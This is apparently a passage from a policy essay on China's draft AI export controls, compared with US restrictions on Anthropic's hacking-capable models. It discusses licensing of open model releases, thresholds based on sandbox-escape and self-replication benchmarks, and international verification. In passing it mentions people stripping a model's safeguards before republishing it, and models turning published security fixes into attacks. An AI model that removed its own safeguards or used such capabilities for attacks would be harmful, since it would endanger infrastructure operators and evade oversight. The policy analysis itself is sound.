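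GLM-5.4 wouldn't reach the threshold for the number of operations either. It builds on GLM-5, and even if Z.ai had repeated all of GLM-5's training with every layer running twice, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The remaining criterion, the ranking, is also the only one likely to catch a small model that a developer made by distillation. But it compares a model with its rivals, so a model in the top ten this year may rank thirtieth next year. The developer could then export it freely, even though its abilities would be just as useful to an attacker. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but much less sense for preventing misuse.

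### The ban on attack technology

The ministry gives misuse as one of its reasons. According to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the ministry's spokesperson said that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired it.

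The draft would therefore ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and changing it to avoid detection, if the technology passes certain benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. These benchmarks include escaping from sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted programs) and self-replication, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that technology for finding security flaws would only need a licence.

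It is unclear whether a general-purpose model can fall under the ban. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think that a system's intended use may matter as well as its ability. If so, the ban covers a program built to attack power stations but probably not the next GLM, even though it can do much of the same work and far more people would download it. If ability alone is enough, the ban could stop a flagship release. The developer couldn't use one of the automatic licences described below, which Akin says are only for technologies on the restricted list. Until the ministry settles this, a Chinese developer takes a risk by advertising high scores on hacking tests, as DeepSeek has done.

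The distinction between attack and defence will also be hard to apply. Finding a flaw in a program is much of the work of attacking it, and GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks. Officials could easily classify two similar models differently. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some of these judgements will be wrong, and that an open model approved by mistake spreads around the world.

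The draft bans the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them under biomedicine, and none of the AI entries in Akin's summary covers a model's biological abilities. A model that could guide a novice through those techniques would apparently need a licence only if it was large or highly ranked.

### The automatic licence

A restricted model that a developer publishes as open source would qualify for an automatic licence. Under this procedure, the ministry says, the company reports the export and can then go ahead. Colville notes that no such procedure exists yet for technology. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days.

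The treatment of a restricted model depends on how foreigners get to use it.

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or other online service | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence, but the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" precisely |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
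| Open-source release | Automatic licence available |

The procedures in the last two rows are the wrong way round if the aim is to prevent misuse. A company that sells a copy of the weights to a foreign bank knows who the buyer is and can require it by contract to keep them secure. An open release makes the same weights available to anyone, including criminals with enough computing power to run them, yet it gets the easier procedure. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, because China wants the world to build on its open models and wants to know when a company sells its best technology privately.

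Going by the available descriptions, an automatic licence doesn't depend on any safety test. It helps safety mainly by giving the government a chance to intervene. Colville thinks the ministries could later use the licence to delay, block or steer releases, even if they now intend mainly to monitor them. The ministry has used ordinary export licences this way. In 2025 its slow handling of applications for rare earths badly disrupted foreign manufacturers' supplies.

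The exemption for public technology makes sense because nobody can recall a published file. But it means that a volunteer in Shanghai who removes K3's safeguards and republishes the model probably hasn't exported anything the rule covers. Because the rule is still a draft, the exemption also gives companies an incentive to publish their largest models before the final version takes effect, as ChinaTalk observes. A developer in a hurry is likely to cut testing before anything else. The ministries could remove the incentive to rush by exempting only technology that was public on the day they announced the draft.

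### From the July meetings to the first registrations

The October proposal was milder than the ideas officials had discussed in the summer. The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 7 July, describes a month of meetings in which the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. CNAS says the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a crime under the national security law. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests, so misuse by private hackers wasn't their only concern.

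Ten days after that report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure. The automatic licence looks like an attempt to encourage open source while keeping AI secure.

The developers apparently influenced the draft. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays an article by a social media outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV, in which two Beijing lawyers compare the draft with a version from some months earlier. They say the ministries adjusted several technical entries as the industry developed and accepted some of the companies' suggestions. Such consultation can prevent clumsy rules, but it also gives the companies a chance to weaken them. Nobody represented the foreign hospitals and utilities that a misused model might harm.

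One part of the package, already in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and to register any already under way. A company must register when it transfers ownership abroad, authorises foreign use or comes under foreign control. The announcement doesn't mention open release, but the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to this. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

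The first registrations went quickly. By 22 October, according to the article relayed by etnet, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster and more cheaply, which Colville had cited as something the rules might cover. The article comes from a state outlet, which has a reason to make the procedure look easy. Still, a wait of at most six days supports Colville's view that the government wants to watch open releases more than obstruct them.

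Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed, so the licences and bans are not yet law, and the exemptions may also change.

Z.ai has gone further than the draft would require. It offers GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers and says it will publish the weights once it has finished strengthening the model's safeguards, but it has not given a date. For GLM-5.3, it announced a two-week delay at the start. Xataka suspects that the company is using safety as the official argument for charging customers who used to get its models free, and that may be part of the reason for the delay. But an open-ended delay lets Z.ai set the date based on test results, which Moonshot could not do with K3 because it had fixed the release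 date in advance.

Xataka also mentions a proposal by Chinese researchers to make such strengthening a standard step for every open model. The registration system would be a convenient place to start, because the ministry already collects a form before release. It could add questions about which tests the developer ran, whether the testers tried removing the safeguards and what the model could do afterwards. What is now a commercial record would then also require developers to report their safety testing before release, which would be little extra work for a company that had already done the tests.

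### The American order of June 2026

The US government's most forceful intervention concerned hosted models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models in June because of their hacking abilities. The order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

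About two weeks later the government partly lifted the order. The Standard reports that Fable came back after Anthropic added new safeguards, while in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. Because both models ran on Anthropic's servers, the government could stop access after release, ask for changes and then allow access again.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) argues from two security evaluations that GLM-5.2 matched or approached the leading American models in the abilities that had prompted the ban, and concludes that the controls had failed. UK AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best hosted models. The order was still useful if it kept the strongest attack abilities from most people for those months.

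The order probably made open models more attractive to foreign businesses. Those that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, and no government can cut off a model that way when it runs on a company's own machines. Xataka reports that the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Revolut may have chosen it for other reasons, such as cost or privacy, and it's hard to tell how many customers changed models because of the June order. But cutting off a supervised model without warning gives people a good reason to choose an unsupervised one.

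The export rule of January 2025 would have controlled weights directly, but the government dropped it that May. SB 53 remains, but its limit on training compute misses an open model that used a fifth as much and is still good at breaking into networks. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 has a similar gap. According to Xataka, the licence requires a safety review only from providers with revenue above $10 billion, which exempts most of the companies that might run the model carelessly. A limit on size or revenue spares small firms paperwork, but it should come with a second test based on what the model can do.

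### Are weights speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects publishing. Opponents could argue that weights are information, which researchers share and study like any other result. The government could answer that people download weights to operate a machine, rather than to learn what their author thinks, and that the state licenses many machines.

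Both arguments have some force, and the answer may depend on the rule. Weidmann removes safeguards because he objects to a few companies deciding what a model may say, and a law against publishing models that express offensive opinions would prove his point. A law about models that can take over a company's network has much less to do with expression. A duty to test a model and report the results would also be easier to defend than a ban, because the developer could still publish. American lawmakers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to begin with duties that apply before release and to base them on dangerous abilities.

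### What other countries can check

States that agree to limit publication can check on one another more easily than states that agree to limit research. Anyone can download a published model, count its weights and test it. If China and the United States agreed to ban the publication of any model that completes a particular simulated attack, either could discover a breach without inspectors in the other's data centres. Hosted models are harder to check, because the provider controls what outsiders see and can change the model after the test.

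Some rules remain hard to verify even with the weights in hand. Outsiders can't tell from the weights how many operations went into training, so they have to estimate the number from the developer's own account, as in the calculation for GLM-5. They can also learn little about the training data. The Chinese draft bans the export of models trained on what the state calls core data. It also requires a licence for those trained on "important data", unless such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets other conditions. No foreign tester could tell whether the share was 0.1% or 0.2%. An international agreement would do better to rely on tested abilities, provided the parties also agree on the tests and the tools that go with them.

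Checking works only after publication, which seriously limits its value. A state that breaks its promise can lose the trust of the others, but the model stays available. A ban on publication also doesn't reveal what a company or an army is doing with a model it never released.

### One unwilling state

A national rule against publishing weights, like one company's restraint, only delays the release of dangerous models. Suppose Chinese open models are six months ahead of all others and Beijing stops its companies from publishing anything better at hacking. After six months, a company elsewhere catches up and publishes its own model, exposing China to the attacks the rule was meant to prevent. If the lead is one month, the rule delays the danger by only one month, and Chinese developers lose their foreign users. Washington would face the same problem if it restricted Meta while Z.ai kept publishing.

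A second country's participation helps most if it is home to the next-best developers. Few countries have companies that can train a model like Kimi K3, so an agreement wouldn't need every country to sign at first. China and the United States could cover most of the strongest open models. Limiting distribution would take more countries, because a leaked or stolen file can stay available if even one country tolerates a model host. This may be one reason Chinese officials discussed making leaks a national security offence.

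Each government would also like the other to move first. China gains influence by giving its models away, particularly in poorer countries. In its answers to the press, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises easier exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It also says there that it supports talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it, on the basis of mutual respect and equality. That condition may be awkward for American officials because they have just threatened Moonshot with sanctions.

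Both governments worry about AI models that are good at hacking. Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June for that reason, and Beijing proposed its ban in October partly because hackers outside any government might get similar tools. As a first step, the two could agree on a hacking test and promise each other 30 days' notice before a company publishes a model that passes it. Neither would have to give up open release or admit that its own companies had been careless. Defenders would have a month to prepare, whereas Moonshot's planned publication date for Kimi K3 was four days after the British and American test results.
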